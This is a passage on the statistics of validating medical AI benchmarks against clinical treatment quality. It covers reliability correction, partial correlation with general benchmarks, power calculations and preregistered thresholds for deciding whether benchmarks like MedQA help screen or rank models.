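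Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, corrects for unreliability but adds no information. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.48 has an interval from 0.12 to 0.73. Dividing by 0.6 gives a corrected estimate of 0.8 with an interval from 0.2 to 1.2, which includes impossible values above 1. Raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 would take six times as many patients, but paying for them is better than relying on the correction.

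High reliability doesn't rule out confounding. If the surgical patients were fitter and the records don't show it, models that often recommend surgery will score highly in both halves of the data, and the ranking will be reliable but wrong.

### Whether the medical benchmark adds anything

Capability tests tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which covers general benchmarks, gives a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 even between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly every test. So a correlation of 0.7 between MedQA scores and treatment quality would not show that MedQA's medical content matters. Testing that would require comparing models with equal general ability.

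If M is the medical benchmark, G the general one and C the clinical score, the correlation of M and C at a fixed level of G is

(r_MC − r_MG × r_GC) / √((1 − r_MG²)(1 − r_GC²)).

Kim and Yoon's figures give a correlation of 0.28 for MedQA with school mathematics as the general test. A study would need about 100 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. With 30 models, it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more, so a null result would be weak evidence against a smaller one.

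Measurement error in the general test can also produce a false positive. Suppose both benchmarks measure only general ability, each with a reliability of 0.91, and general ability correlates at 0.6 with treatment quality. The formula still gives about 0.15 for the medical benchmark, because a second noisy measurement of the same ability improves the prediction. Averaging several general benchmarks reduces this problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses a statistical model that includes both measurement error and the size of the language model. Kearns found that the capabilities simpler methods extract from benchmark scores are often little more than proxies for model size.

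The general benchmarks should also use the same answer format as the medical one. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. If MedQA is multiple-choice and the general test is an essay that another model grades, a difference between them could come from the format alone.

### Deciding in advance what would count

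With two scoring standards, several benchmarks and various subsets of models, the team will find an impressive correlation by chance. It should therefore name one benchmark, one clinical score and the rules below before anyone sees the results. The threshold of 0.3 is a judgment, based on the view that a benchmark that ranks only 60% of pairs correctly is of little use.

| Conclusion | Result that would support it |
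|---|---|
| The benchmark can screen out weak models | Across all models, the whole interval is above 0.3, and no model below the cut-off gives acceptable recommendations |
| The benchmark can rank strong models | Among the strong models alone, the whole interval is above 0.3 |
| The benchmark is useful for neither | Across all models, the whole interval is below 0.3 after correction for unreliability, and the clinical score has a reliability of at least 0.7 |
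| Undecided | Anything else |

Screening is the least demanding use of benchmark scores, and even critics of benchmarks accept it. The position paper *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks should help find candidate models, not justify using them. The team should set the cut-off on one group of models and test it on another, because a cut-off will look good on the models used to set it. If ten new models fall below the cut-off and none gives acceptable recommendations, up to 26% of such models could still be acceptable. A hospital might therefore occasionally reject a good model, which matters little when it has many others to choose from.

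It is much harder to show that a benchmark can rank strong models. With ten such models, the observed correlation would have to be at least 0.83. If the true correlation were 0.9 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation would be 0.71, so a study of that size would probably fail to show that even an excellent benchmark works. The study would need about 30 strong models from different developers, and there may not be that many.

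A finding of "neither" also needs more models than most teams will have. Even if the observed correlation is exactly zero, the confidence interval falls entirely below 0.3 only with 44 or more models, before any correction for unreliability. A study with 30 models is therefore unlikely to show that a benchmark is useless, though it can show that one is useful for screening.
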